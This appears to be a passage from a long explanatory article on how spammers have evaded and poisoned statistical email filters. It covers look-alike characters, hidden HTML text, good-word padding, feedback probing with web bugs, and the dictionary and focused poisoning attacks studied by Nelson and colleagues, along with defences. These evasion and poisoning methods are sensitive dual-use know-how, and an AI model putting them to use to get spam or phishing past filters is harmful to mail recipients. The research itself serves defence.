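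Look-alike characters added almost nothing, and synonyms were limited because some words, such as "Viagra", have none. The program found no synonym for 23% of the words it tried to replace, and some that it did find were poor. It changed "link" to "nexus" and "go" to "locomote", and produced the phrase "weight passing results" in an advertisement for a diet product. Karlberger and colleagues suggested having a person pick the versions that read well. They had also switched off SpamAssassin's learning, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the filter would have adapted to the attack through retraining. A spammer could slow that adaptation by choosing synonyms at random, which worked about as well and allowed an average of 992 versions of each message.

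Graham wrote in 2003 that rewriting spam in less suspicious language was the only strategy likely to succeed. He said automating it "would take AI", which spammers now have.

### Reading what the recipient reads

The obvious defence is to undo the disguise before counting words. POPFile removed HTML comments, rejoined split words, merged letters separated by the same character, and converted the numerical ways of writing a web address to one standard form. Character normalization does the same for spelling, mapping "1" to "i" and "é" to "e" before the filter looks up a word.

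Each of these repairs handles a trick that someone has already noticed. In 2003, Graham-Cumming concluded that filters would probably need a rendering engine, the part of a browser that works out what appears on the screen. A filter with one could discard white text on a white background and read a table's strips in the right order. But rendering every message took a lot of computing power on a busy mail server, and the filter had to reproduce the quirks of the recipient's software as well as the official rules. Internet Explorer, for instance, treated invalid characters in colour codes as zeros, so "#zFtygn" produced the same very dark red as "#0F0000". Spammers used this to hide text from filters that understood only valid codes.

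Gmail had a similar problem even though Google controlled both the filter and the display. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a spammer who noticed that when the same multipart attachment appeared several times, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer added a first part filled with reputable domains so that the classifier would take them into account but recipients would not see them. A similar trick in the 2003 catalogue used a message whose HTML part offered a mortgage and whose plain-text part held a passage about letting farms.

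### Had filters gone back to manual rules?

People had adopted learned filters partly to avoid endlessly rewriting rules. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, complained that this work had returned. The classifier learned, but the parser, which splits up the text, followed fixed rules written by a programmer. Every copy of a filter therefore parsed mail the same way, and spammers could find a weakness by trial and error. He traced nearly every recent attack to the parser.

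His remedy, adaptive parsing, let the filter choose which characters separate one token from the next. The filter counts a token as useful if its spam probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9. It then checks which characters appear mostly in useful tokens and which mostly in useless ones. In his example, the tokens are THE (0.55), HUGE (0.80), FICKLE (0.02), FOX (0.03) and LEFT (0.97). F appears only in the useful tokens, so it stays part of words. The filter treats H, which appears only in the useless ones, as a separator when it reads the next message, and keeps the change if the new tokens are more useful.

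The results look strange but can be effective. One real filter learned the token "igh", which matched "High", "H-IGH" and "|-|igh", and gave it a spam probability of 0.94. Zdziarski gave several such examples but no error rates, so it is hard to know how much the method helped overall.

Bratko had already shown that a filter could work without a parser. His filter used a text-compression method that predicts each character from up to six characters before it. He trained one model on spam and another on ham, and the filter chose whichever made the whole message more probable. "V1agra" shares most of its character sequences with "Viagra", so training on one spelling helps the filter recognize the other. In the 2005 spam trials at TREC, a series of public evaluations of text software, Bratko's filter missed 20% of spam when set to block one legitimate message in 10,000, while the SpamBayes entry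 missed 78%. The trials used ordinary mail, not a selection of disguised messages, so disguises can't account for all of the difference.

Google later added a learned word encoder to Gmail. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the encoder, which converts the first 16 characters of each word into binary numbers and so needs no fixed vocabulary. A small neural network turns these into a list of 256 numbers. The researchers trained the network on words from 157 languages and misspelled copies of them, so that a word and its misspellings get similar lists. Most of what a classifier has learned about "pills" can then apply to "p1lls" the first time it appears.

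In a test on news articles, attacks that altered characters succeeded 45% of the time against a classifier using RETVec, compared with 71% against one using SentencePiece, a common tool that splits text into word fragments.

Google's *Improving text classification* (2023) reports that RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the model's use of Google's AI chips by 83%. The 38% almost certainly refers to the spam that the old model had missed. The research paper describes a test on Google's internal mail data in which RETVec caught 38% of that missed spam. The share of all spam caught in the test rose by only about half a percentage point, which implies that the old model missed roughly 1.3% of spam and the new one 0.8%.

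RETVec supports half of Zdziarski's complaint, since hand-written parsing was a weakness and learning from misspellings worked better than listing them. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) also found that training a phishing detector on text with deliberate character errors protected it far better than disturbing its internal representation of words. The second method left the detector at 60.5% accuracy with 20% noise.

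But he exaggerated when he wrote that spammers had left many filters helpless, since ordinary retraining dealt with most misspellings, as Graham's scores show. His own remedy wouldn't have stopped the Gmail trick, because better separators don't show which part of a message appears on the screen. The remaining manual work was mostly deciding what text to give the classifier.

Recent email attacks use hidden text more than look-alike letters. In a sample of about 385 phishing emails, *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) found long invisible strings of random characters in 58, words split by HTML tags in 16, and look-alike letters in only one. *Too salty to handle*, by the security group Cisco Talos, also found hidden text widespread in malicious email in 2025. Look-alike letters remain useful in text messages, however. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that they and invisible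 characters survive delivery, look normal on Android and iOS phones, and mislead spam detectors.

The table trick has also returned. *A phishing campaign with QR codes rendered using an HTML table* (Kopriva, 2026) describes phishing messages from December 2025 that contained QR codes, the square barcodes a phone can scan to open a link. Security products could already detect such codes in images, but these messages contained no images. The senders had drawn each code from hundreds of tiny black and white table cells. A phone could scan the code from the screen, while a filter that read only the text would have found a few harmless lines and an empty table.

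## Adding innocent words to spam

A spammer can leave "Cheap pills, order today" unchanged and add other text to outweigh it. A *good word attack* evades a filter by adding words that are more common in ham than in spam. A *random-word attack* adds words drawn at random from a dictionary. Spam padded with random words was circulating by November 2003. That month, Malayter (2003) told other SpamBayes users in *spam designed to defeat Bayesian filters* that links and headers usually still identified such messages as spam.

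How much an added word helps depends on its score. SpamBayes gave the pills message a score of 0.95. The table shows what happens when the spammer adds words that all share one score.

| Words added | Score of each word | Score of the message |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.95 (spam) |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.49 (unsure) |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 (ham) |

A word scores 0.10 if it is about nine times as common in ham as in spam. Adding eight such words gets the message into the inbox. Adding a hundred words that are only slightly more common in ham has no effect, because SpamBayes ignores scores between 0.4 and 0.6. So the spammer has to know which words have low scores in the recipient's filter.

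### Graham's argument

Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, argued that spammers could never know which innocent words to add. His filter judged a message by its fifteen most telling words, so no number of neutral words like "onion" could make up for "viagra". Only especially innocent words could do that, and those were the names of the recipient's friends and family and the terms the recipient used at work, which were different for every person.

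"Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost like a password to Graham's inbox, because he got a lot of mail about it and no spam that mentioned it. One spam got past his filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and "morris", a friend's name. Most people's filters would have treated all three words as neutral.

The argument depends on four claims, none of which holds everywhere: that neutral words carry no weight, that strongly innocent words are personal to each recipient, that spammers can't discover them, and that each recipient has a separate filter.

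Nearly neutral words can affect a message's spam score unless the filter discards them. POPFile used every word in a message except those on a short list of very common ones, and it counted each repetition separately. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) took a pharmacy advertisement that one user's POPFile rated 99.98% likely to be spam and added the word "one" a thousand times. In that user's mail, "one" was very slightly ham-like, with a probability of 0.536 for ham and 0.464 for spam. Each copy lowered the log odds of spam by only 0.14, but a thousand copies lowered them by 143, far more than the advertisement's original total of 8.7. About 61 copies would have been enough to make ham more likely than spam.

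A spammer could do this without knowing anything about the recipient. Guillion and Graham-Cumming looked up 100 very common English words in the records of several long-time POPFile users and found that between 50% and 80% were at least slightly ham-like. A word picked at random from the list would therefore make a message look more legitimate at least half the time, even though POPFile users normally reported that the filter missed less than 1% of spam.

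The flaw was specific to POPFile's design and easy to fix. The filter could cap the number of times it counted a word in one message, ignore more common words, or ignore words with a probability close to 0.5. SpamBayes and DSPAM counted each word only once per message, so repeating a word had no effect.

### Discovering one person's innocent words

Graham-Cumming had already described attacks on POPFile, his own filter, in a talk at the 2004 MIT Spam Conference. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) summarises them. He started with a passive attack, one that used no feedback from the filter, and added random words to a short spam. POPFile delivered 0.04% of the altered messages.

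He then tried an active attack, which uses test messages to learn how the filter responds. He sent 10,000 copies of the spam to a single user, each with different random words and a web bug, a remote image that the recipient's email program fetches from the sender's server when it displays the message. Each fetch showed that a copy had got through. A second Bayesian filter learned from the results which words were associated with delivery. The attack produced a small set of words that would get a spam past the filter. Atwood's *POPFile vs. POPFile* describes this as an "evil" POPFile beating a good one.

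"Berkshire" and "Marriott" were apparently among these words. In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list discussion of the experiment, Peters (2004) guessed that Graham-Cumming had been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Graham was therefore right that the best words are personal, but wrong that a spammer has no way to find them. Graham-Cumming called the attack impractical, since it took 10,000 messages to find the words for just one inbox. Email programs could also stop it by blocking remote images, as Outlook Express began to do by default for unknown senders with a 2004 update to Windows XP.

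Montanaro (2004) pointed out an easier method in the same discussion. Spammers already collected addresses from public web pages and could pick up a few unusual words from each page as they went. The method didn't have to work on everyone, because any increase in the share of spam that people opened would be profitable. Graham-Cumming (2004) replied that he had tried it on himself. About 40% of the uncommon words he found near his address online were "pure ham" to his filter, though the method worked less well than sending test messages. But he was a well-known programmer with far more text online than most people, and a spammer could collect nothing from someone who never posted in public.

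Peters had occasionally seen a simpler trick, in which the spammer replied to a victim's post on a public mailing list, keeping the subject line and quoting the whole post. He thought this would get past almost any personal filter but was a poor way to sell anything, because people who open what looks like a reply and find an advertisement are more likely to get angry than to buy.

### Common words and whose mail trained the filter

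A bulk sender would rather have words that work on everybody, and common English words are the obvious candidates. Wittel and Wu tested these in 2004 on a spam that contained little more than the line "Erase E-Spyware from your computer" and a link. They trained two open-source filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, on mail drawn from a pool of 3,000 spams and 3,000 legitimate messages from public archives. They then padded the spam with 10 to 400 words, making 1,000 versions at each length.

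CRM114 caught every version. Common words even raised its spam score, perhaps because it looks at sequences of words as well as single ones. With 50 common words added, SpamBayes marked nearly every version "unsure", and with 100 it passed 94% of them as ham. Even random words worked if there were enough of them. Training SpamBayes on the original spam beforehand helped only a little, and it still passed 74% of the versions as ham with 100 common words.

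The SpamBayes developers were suspicious of the test. In a mailing-list thread titled *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, Meyer (2004) objected that the test message had only two headers, the sender and the subject. SpamBayes normally gets a lot of evidence from headers. Pitt (2004) pointed out that real spam always carries a record of the computers that relayed it. Meyer also disliked that Wittel and Wu had mixed spam from one archive with ham from another and had removed spam-like words from their list of common words.

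According to conference notes on the Apache Software Foundation's wiki, one of the two researchers explained that they left out the headers because the spam and ham had come through different sets of computers, so the filter could have separated them by headers alone. When spam and ham come from different archives, a test overstates the filter's accuracy if it includes headers and understates it if it doesn't.

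Meyer then reran the test with 10,000 common words, once with public mail and once with his own. Each cell in the table shows how many of 1,000 versions SpamBayes marked as spam, unsure and ham, in that order.

| Words added | Wittel and Wu, random words | Wittel and Wu, common words | Meyer, public mail | Meyer, his own mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 | 7 / 674 / 319 | 657 / 343 / 0 |
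| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 | 0 / 219 / 781 | 505 / 495 / 0 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 | 0 / 14 / 986 | 387 / 613 / 0 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 | 0 / 25 / 975 | 173 / 827 / 0 |

Both of Meyer's runs used the same bare message, so the difference between them came from whose mail had trained the filter, not from the missing headers. Pitt had suspected this, reasoning that 3,000 messages from a public archive probably contain many more common words than one person's mail does. Epler (2004) checked 100 common words in his own filter and found that few were more than slightly ham-like.

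Common words never got the spam into Meyer's inbox, as Graham's argument predicts for a personal filter. However, the filter marked most of the padded versions "unsure" rather than spam, and the test used only one person's mail. When Meyer trained the filter only on messages it had misclassified or marked "unsure", longer padding made the spam easier to catch. The filter caught 78% of the versions with 100 added words and 92% of those with 400.

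### One filter for everyone

Many people didn't have a personal filter. Blosser and Josephsen's *Scalable Centralized Bayesian Spam Mitigation with Bogofilter* (2004) describes a filter that used a single shared word list for more than 2,000 accounts at an American hospital alliance. They had feared that sharing would ruin its accuracy, but they estimated that it blocked 98% to 99% of spam. In more than a year, users reported only two business messages blocked through the filter's own error. Shared filters were evidently good enough to use, and they save each user the trouble of training one.

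Graham urged AOL and Microsoft to start their users on a filter built from everybody's mail. He reasoned that the few people who respond to spam are also the ones who wouldn't bother to train a filter from scratch. He expected each copy to adapt to its owner later, but until then the same innocent words could help spam get past every copy.

Lowd and Meek measured how well good word attacks work on a shared filter, again using labelled Hotmail messages. No volunteer had labelled enough messages to train a personal filter, so the 500,000 training messages came from many users. These all dated from before May 2004, and the 10,000 test messages came from other users in the first week of that month.

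They compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter. Both add up word weights, but naive Bayes computes each weight from that word's own counts, while a maximum entropy filter adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels of the training messages as well as possible. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam when both blocked the same share of legitimate mail.

To compare the attacks, Lowd and Meek rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then lowers a message's score by a hundredth of that distance, and adding any set of words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam past the filter.

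They tried three ways of choosing words without any response from the filter:

- Take random words from a dictionary.
- Take the most frequent words in ordinary English. Lowd and Meek used lists from Reuters news articles, written English, spoken English and USENET, an early system of online discussion groups.
- Take words that are much more frequent in those sources than in a public archive of recent spam.

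The last method needs no legitimate email, which is hard for a spammer to get. It is also similar to how naive Bayes computes its weights. The table shows how many words, at each list's average weight, a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam past the filter. The ranges cover the four sources of English.

| Choice of words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Makes the message look worse | Makes the message look worse |
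| Frequent in English | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Frequent in English compared with spam | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |

Adding random words made a message look more like spam, because so many spams already contained them. Adding frequent words helped, but a four-word advertisement followed by a thousand other words looks strange. The attack became practical when words were chosen by comparing their frequency in ordinary text with their frequency in spam. The list made from news articles was the best against naive Bayes, where 112 words were needed, and the worst against maximum entropy, where 735 were needed, so a spammer who didn't know which filter was in use might have picked badly. The USENET list was safer, since 257 of its words would have been enough against either filter.

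Words from a 1987 newswire archive helped spam get past the filter, even though the archive contains nothing about any Hotmail user's friends or work. This worked because a filter trained on many people's mail learns what legitimate mail in general looks like, and a spammer can guess that from published text.

Spammers also added reputable web addresses to their messages. According to Apache's conference notes on a Microsoft talk, these appeared in 10% of the spam received by the same Hotmail volunteers in 2004, and in none of the previous year's sample.

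### Searching with test messages

An attacker with an account behind the filter can test words instead of guessing. In Graham-Cumming's active attack, however, a message far above the spam threshold stays blocked even after a few words are added, so the attacker learns nothing. Lowd and Meek avoided this by first searching for the threshold, as in their companion paper. The attacker changes a legitimate message into spam, one word at a time, until the filter blocks it. The last two versions differ by a single word and fall just on either side of the threshold.

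The *First-N* search adds words from a dictionary, one at a time, to the barely-spam message. If the filter lets the message through, the word is a good one. The search stops once it has found as many good words as the attacker wants, without determining which are strongest.

The *Best-N* search ranks the good words by testing them against bad words. The attacker first finds bad words by adding dictionary words to the barely-ham message and seeing which ones get it blocked. The attacker then adds one of these bad words to the barely-spam message, along with each good word in turn. If the message gets through, the good word outweighs the bad one. Each bad word splits the good words into a stronger and a weaker group. The attacker keeps the stronger group and repeats the test with other bad words until only the best remain.

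The table shows how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam past the filter, with the average number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive list | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

First-N looks like the better choice. Against the maximum entropy filter, it cuts the padding from 149 words to 20 using about 4,000 test messages, while Best-N saves only 11 more words and needs about 65,000 more tests. Whether either method is worthwhile depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages reasonable for getting 10 million advertisements delivered, but considered even 10,000 possibly too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. The effort that made the attack on Graham-Cumming's inbox impractical can therefore be justified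 against a large provider.

### Why the more accurate filter was easier to beat

On the rescaled weights, the strongest good word had a weight of −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter. Two words with a weight of −0.63 would get half of the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter. The average good word was about equally strong in both filters, at −0.024 and −0.023, so the difference was almost entirely in the strongest words.

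This explains why the ranking depends on the attack. Guessed lists mostly contain words of moderate weight, and against them the maximum entropy filter did slightly better than naive Bayes at its weakest (149 words against 112). A search with test messages finds the few very strong words, and the maximum entropy filter has more of those.

Naive Bayes counts related words as separate evidence, which makes it overconfident but probably also helps protect it against added innocent words. The double counting pushes a typical spam's score far above the threshold compared with the weight of any single word. Maximum entropy accounts for the overlap between related words, so the attacker has less surplus evidence to cancel in a typical spam.

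Lowd and Meek tried to make the maximum entropy filter harder to evade by penalising large weights more heavily during training. The attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words and up to three times as many test messages. The filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and an even heavier penalty would have made it less accurate on ordinary mail.

The filters also became more vulnerable when Lowd and Meek briefly set them to block less legitimate mail, 5% instead of 10%.

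### Retraining and secrecy

Retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek found effective. They padded each spam with words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 good ones, stopping as soon as it got past the filter, or sent it unchanged if 100 words weren't enough. Before retraining, padding with First-N words reduced the amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked by 62.5%, and padding with Best-N words reduced it by 87.2%. For the maximum entropy filter, the amount fell by more than 99.7% in both cases. Lowd and Meek then added 5,000 new messages, including the padded spams, to the training data and duplicated these messages to give them more weight. In the next test, the largest reduction was 0.15%, and in the other three cases the filters blocked slightly more spam than before the attack.

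The figures are impressive, but the final test used padding from the same lists as the training messages. In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) point out that retraining works only when new spam uses the words the filter has just learned. A spammer could use a First-N search to get a new list with a few thousand test messages. Lowd and Meek admitted they were assuming, and hoping, that filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. Training on padded spam may also teach the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and block legitimate mail.

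Looking for the padding itself doesn't help much, because a spammer can hide the word list in passages of plausible prose.

Another idea is to make the filter's answers unreliable so that attackers learn less from test messages. Suppose the filter deliberately gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. An attacker can send each test five times and take the majority answer, which will be wrong less than 1% of the time. Meanwhile, the filter misfiles a tenth of everyone's mail. Lowd and Meek also considered adding errors only near the threshold. That does less damage to ordinary mail, but the attacker could then use inconsistent answers to identify messages close to the threshold, which both searches need to find.

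Graham-Cumming thought it trivial to defeat active attacks by cutting off all feedback to the sender, which means blocking web bugs and not reporting messages as undeliverable. This works for a personal filter but not for a public webmail service, where the attacker can open an account and check its inbox.

Hiding a filter's decisions from spammers also hides them from legitimate senders whose mail is blocked. Blosser and Josephsen's mail servers refused spam while the sender's computer was still connected, so that legitimate senders would know at once and could follow up, but this also told spammers which messages had been blocked. The two administrators had already noticed spammers watching which messages got through and changing their messages to avoid earlier filters, and they accepted that they might one day have to stop giving a clear refusal.

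### Judging the parts of a message separately

Good words work because a filter adds up the whole message, so innocent text in one place cancels an advertisement in another. Jorgensen and colleagues changed that rule. They divided each message into parts and called it spam if any part was spam:

P(message is spam) = 1 − Π P(part is ham)

where the product runs over the parts. They tried several ways of dividing a message. The simplest cuts it in half, since spammers usually put the padding at the beginning or the end. The most successful sorts the words by their past record into spam-like, neutral and ham-like groups and treats each group as a part. "Cheap", "pills" and "order" then go into one group, and "today" goes into another with any good words that the spammer adds.

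In an example without the neutral group, the filter gives the spam-like part a 99% chance of being spam and the ham-like part a 1% chance. The message's probability of being spam is then 1 − 0.01 × 0.99, or 99.01%. If the spammer adds enough good words to lower the ham-like part's chance to zero, the message still scores 99%.

The researchers tested this on 36,674 messages from TREC's 2006 collection. They sorted the messages by date into eleven batches, trained the filters on each batch and tested them on the next. They set every filter so that 90% of what it blocked was really spam, then added up to 500 good words to half of the test spam. In a separate test, they assumed the attacker knew the filter perfectly, and added to all of the spam every good word that the filter used. Logistic regression in this table is another name for the two-class maximum entropy filter.

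| Filter | Spam caught, no padding | 500 good words in half the spam | Perfect knowledge, all spam padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 53.1% | 3.4% |
| Logistic regression | 98.6% | 56.7% | 5.7% |
| Logistic regression on halves | 97.2% | 67.3% | 41.6% |
| Logistic regression on word groups | 96.3% | 92.7% | 74.3% |

Only half of the spam in the 500-word test was padded, so a filter that caught 50% of the spam was missing nearly every padded message. Sorting words into groups prevented most of these misses, even though the filter hadn't been trained on any padded spam. However, it also made the filter miss about two more spam messages in a hundred when nobody was attacking.

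Cutting messages in half was easier to defeat. When the researchers scattered the good words through the advertisement, three before and three after every six words, the share of spam caught fell from 67.3% to 50.6%. Scattering doesn't affect the word-group method, which ignores position. But against an attacker with perfect knowledge, even that method caught only about three-quarters of the spam, and nearly a quarter of what it blocked was legitimate. The researchers considered every filter in that test beaten for practical purposes.

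They also tested Bratko's compression filter, which has no word list to attack. Padded spam got past it too, and the amount depended on how much of each message the filter read. By default it read only the first 2,500 bytes, which may have cut off much of the padding at the end. When it read 10,000 bytes, it caught 62.7% of the spam. Training it on spam with only ten added good words undid the damage from any amount of padding, but again the new words came from the same list.

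Jorgensen and colleagues also tried ignoring innocent words completely. A logistic regression filter trained only on spam-like words was immune to padding, but it never caught more than 72.3% of spam. The filter needs innocent words to recognise legitimate mail, even though spammers can borrow them.

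## Poisoning the mail a filter learns from

Retraining raises the spam scores of good words added to spam, which protects the filter against them. In December 2003 a SpamBayes user found that the filter was scoring spam full of random words at 10% or less. *More "spam of the future" lately?* (Montanaro, 2003) quotes the developer Tim Peters's advice to keep training until whatever looked innocent in those messages no longer did.

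The recipient's friends and colleagues use many of the same words that spammers use to pad their messages. If the filter learns from enough padded spam, it may start to block mail from those friends and colleagues. This is poisoning because it changes the filter itself, and it can happen even when every training message is labeled correctly.

### The dispute over whether poisoning worked

Graham-Cumming collected opinions for *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* and noticed that they matched what each person was selling. The security companies Postini and Cloudmark, which sold filters that weren't Bayesian, claimed that poisoning worked. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, claimed that the tricks had little success, if any. Graham, who had built a Bayesian filter, thought spammers couldn't work out which words to use. Graham-Cumming had an interest too, because he wrote POPFile, though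 he had already published attacks on it.

They were also partly arguing about different things. Cloudmark's chief scientist and Graham were both discussing evasion, in which spam gets delivered because it contains innocent words. Postini described evasion too, but added that when users correct the filter's mistake, the innocent words acquire spam scores and the filter begins to block legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming called attacks that get spam delivered type I and attacks that cause false positives type II. Most of the published research concerned type I.

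Stern, Mason and Shepherd provided the evidence for type II in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (2004). They used Ling-Spam, one of the collections from Dalvi and colleagues' experiments. They added 102 words to each spam, two of them in the subject line, choosing the words at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words. Nearly all the words on the list also occurred in the collection, where they made up 43% of the text. They then trained and tested a naive Bayes filter with and without the added words.

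The filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that were spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%. That works out to roughly 235 of the 2,412 legitimate messages being blocked, up from about 87. A version of the filter that used only the most informative words did better, but its precision still fell from 94.5% to 84.5%. Both versions caught all of the padded spam, compared with 99.6% of the unpadded spam.

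So the padding harmed the recipient without helping the sender. Stern and colleagues compared the spammers' position to a prisoner's dilemma. The attack needed all the biggest spammers to take part, but any one of them could get more mail delivered by leaving the padding out. The researchers also expected the attack to take a very long time to affect an established filter, which had already counted a lot of clean mail.

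Graham-Cumming added an attack of his own, which made the filter miss spam by changing what it had learned. A spammer can make the usual spam words less common in spam by sending a great many spams that contain none of them. Suppose 27,000 such messages join the 3,000 spams that trained the filter in the "Cheap pills, order today" example. Each of the four words is now a tenth as common in spam, which divides the odds that the message is spam by 10,000. There is also ten times as much spam, which multiplies the odds by ten. They fall from 1,080:1 to about even.

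He tried this on a filter that trained itself on its own classifications. Each attack message had a header copied from a real spam and a body of one random eight-letter word, such as "HLAHEJGE". The test mail was his own, 6,658 legitimate messages and 3,417 spams. With 100 attack messages for every real spam, 341,700 in all, the share of spam caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. This drop was much smaller than one would expect from the arithmetic for the pills message, probably in part because the copied headers kept training the filter to recognize spam headers.

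The attack got 101 more spams delivered, but each one took about 3,400 junk messages. It also slightly reduced the number of legitimate messages blocked. A filter could defeat it by deleting rarely seen words from its records or by not training automatically on every message. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to counter. Two years later, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, did far more damage with about a hundred messages.

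### How a correct label does harm

Nelson and colleagues imagined an organisation that retrains SpamBayes every week or so on everyone's mail. They assumed that the attacker can write the body of a message but not choose its headers, and that the filter always learns the attacker's messages as spam.

An attacker can easily get messages into the training data. An organisation that trains on all its mail will include them automatically, and someone labelling the mail by hand will correctly mark them as spam. Even a filter that trains only on its mistakes might learn from them, if the attacker can write messages that it misclassifies.

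The damage occurs because the filter counts a spam label against every word in the message, even though the person who applied it was judging the message as a whole.

Take a filter trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and a word that appears in 10 of the spams and 200 of the hams. By the SpamBayes formula its raw score is

0.002 / (0.002 + 0.04) = 0.05

Now the filter trains on 101 attack messages that all contain the word. It has appeared in 111 of 5,101 spams, or 2.18%, and its score is

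0.0218 / (0.0218 + 0.04) = 0.35

The word is still evidence of ham, but much weaker. The table compares it with a more common word and a rarer one, which were both equally ham-like before the attack.

| Hams containing the word | Spams containing the word | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

(The filter also pulls each score toward 0.5, but that changes these figures by only about 0.02 at most.)

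The rarest word changes most because the attack raises every word's frequency in spam by about the same amount, nearly 2 percentage points, which is the attack messages' share of all spam. This increase hardly matters for a word that appears in 40% of ham, but it is about five times the ham frequency of a word that appears in 0.4% of ham. As a rule of thumb, a ham-like word becomes evidence of spam if the share of ham containing it is smaller than the attacker's share of spam.

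The attack has an even larger effect on a word the filter has never seen. Before the attack, the word scores 0.5 and the filter ignores it. After appearing in 101 spams and no ham, it scores 0.995 and will count heavily against the first legitimate message that contains it.

Suppose a colleague's message has eight telling words, four like the one in the second row of the table and four like the one in the third. Before the attack, SpamBayes gives the message a score of 0.00. After the attack, the score is 0.77, which SpamBayes classifies as "unsure". If the message also contains one word that the filter had not seen before the attack, the score is 0.94 and the message goes to the spam folder.

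### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker can do the most damage by including every possible word in the attack messages. Adding a word to an attack message doesn't change the scores of the other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Extra words therefore can't weaken the attack and may strengthen it.

In a *dictionary attack*, the attacker can't send every possible word but comes close by sending spam that contains a huge vocabulary, so that the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam. The attacker doesn't have to guess the recipient's most innocent words, so Graham's argument offers no protection. Stern and colleagues had proposed moving a word's score toward neutral if a stranger could easily guess that the recipient uses it. The attack gets around much of this remedy because the filter would still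 trust unusual words, and their scores are the ones the attack changes most, provided the words are in the attacker's list. The list would often lack names.

The researchers tried the attack on mail from TREC's 2005 collection, which combines real email from the energy company Enron with spam. They built inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and used two word lists. One was the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary. The other was the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet posts, which included slang and common misspellings. They also simulated an ideal attack that contained every token in the mail.

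The filter misclassified 36% of ham under the Usenet attack when 101 attack messages made up 1% of its training data. Nelson and colleagues thought most people would get no benefit from the filter at that point. A spammer might want that, since somebody who turns the filter off will see the advertisements.

Barreno and colleagues later repeated the attacks on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with the attacker again controlling 1% of the training mail, and reported the errors in more detail.

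| Attack | Ham delivered | Ham marked unsure | Ham marked spam | Spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

About ten messages were enough to keep more than half of the ham out of the inbox. The poisoned filter also caught more spam, as in the 2004 experiment, so anyone who checked only how much spam got through would have thought the filter had improved.

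The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged that by the time the attacker had sent 204 messages, about 2% of the total, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. These figures imply that each attack message was as long as a novel, while an ordinary message in the collection had just under 300 tokens.

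A simple countermeasure would be to limit how much the filter learns from any one message. If it used only 1,000 tokens from each, an attacker who spread the Usenet list over 101 messages would get each word into about one of them, far too few to matter. The attacker could respond by choosing the 1,000 most useful words and repeating them in every message. Stern and colleagues did roughly that with common words, and it worked, but such an attack would not affect most of the recipient's rarer words.

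### The focused attack

An attacker who knows something about a particular message doesn't need the dictionary. In a *focused attack*, the attacker sends spam containing the likely words of one expected legitimate message, so that the filter learns to block that message. For instance, a contractor who wants to block rival bids could fill spam with the names of the competing companies, their products and their employees. Bids often follow a template, which makes more of the words predictable.

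Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate messages as targets and gave the attacker some chance of guessing each word in them. The attacker sent 300 messages to an inbox of 5,000, which is 6% of the training mail, though the figure in the paper is 16%. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

The attack can work with so few correct guesses because a guessed word becomes much more spam-like, while the other words become only slightly more ham-like. They shift because they now appear in a smaller share of the spam. With 300 attack messages added to 2,500 spams, the rule of thumb implies that a guessed ham-like word will become evidence of spam unless more than about a tenth of ham contains it. Very few of the words that identify a particular bid are that common.

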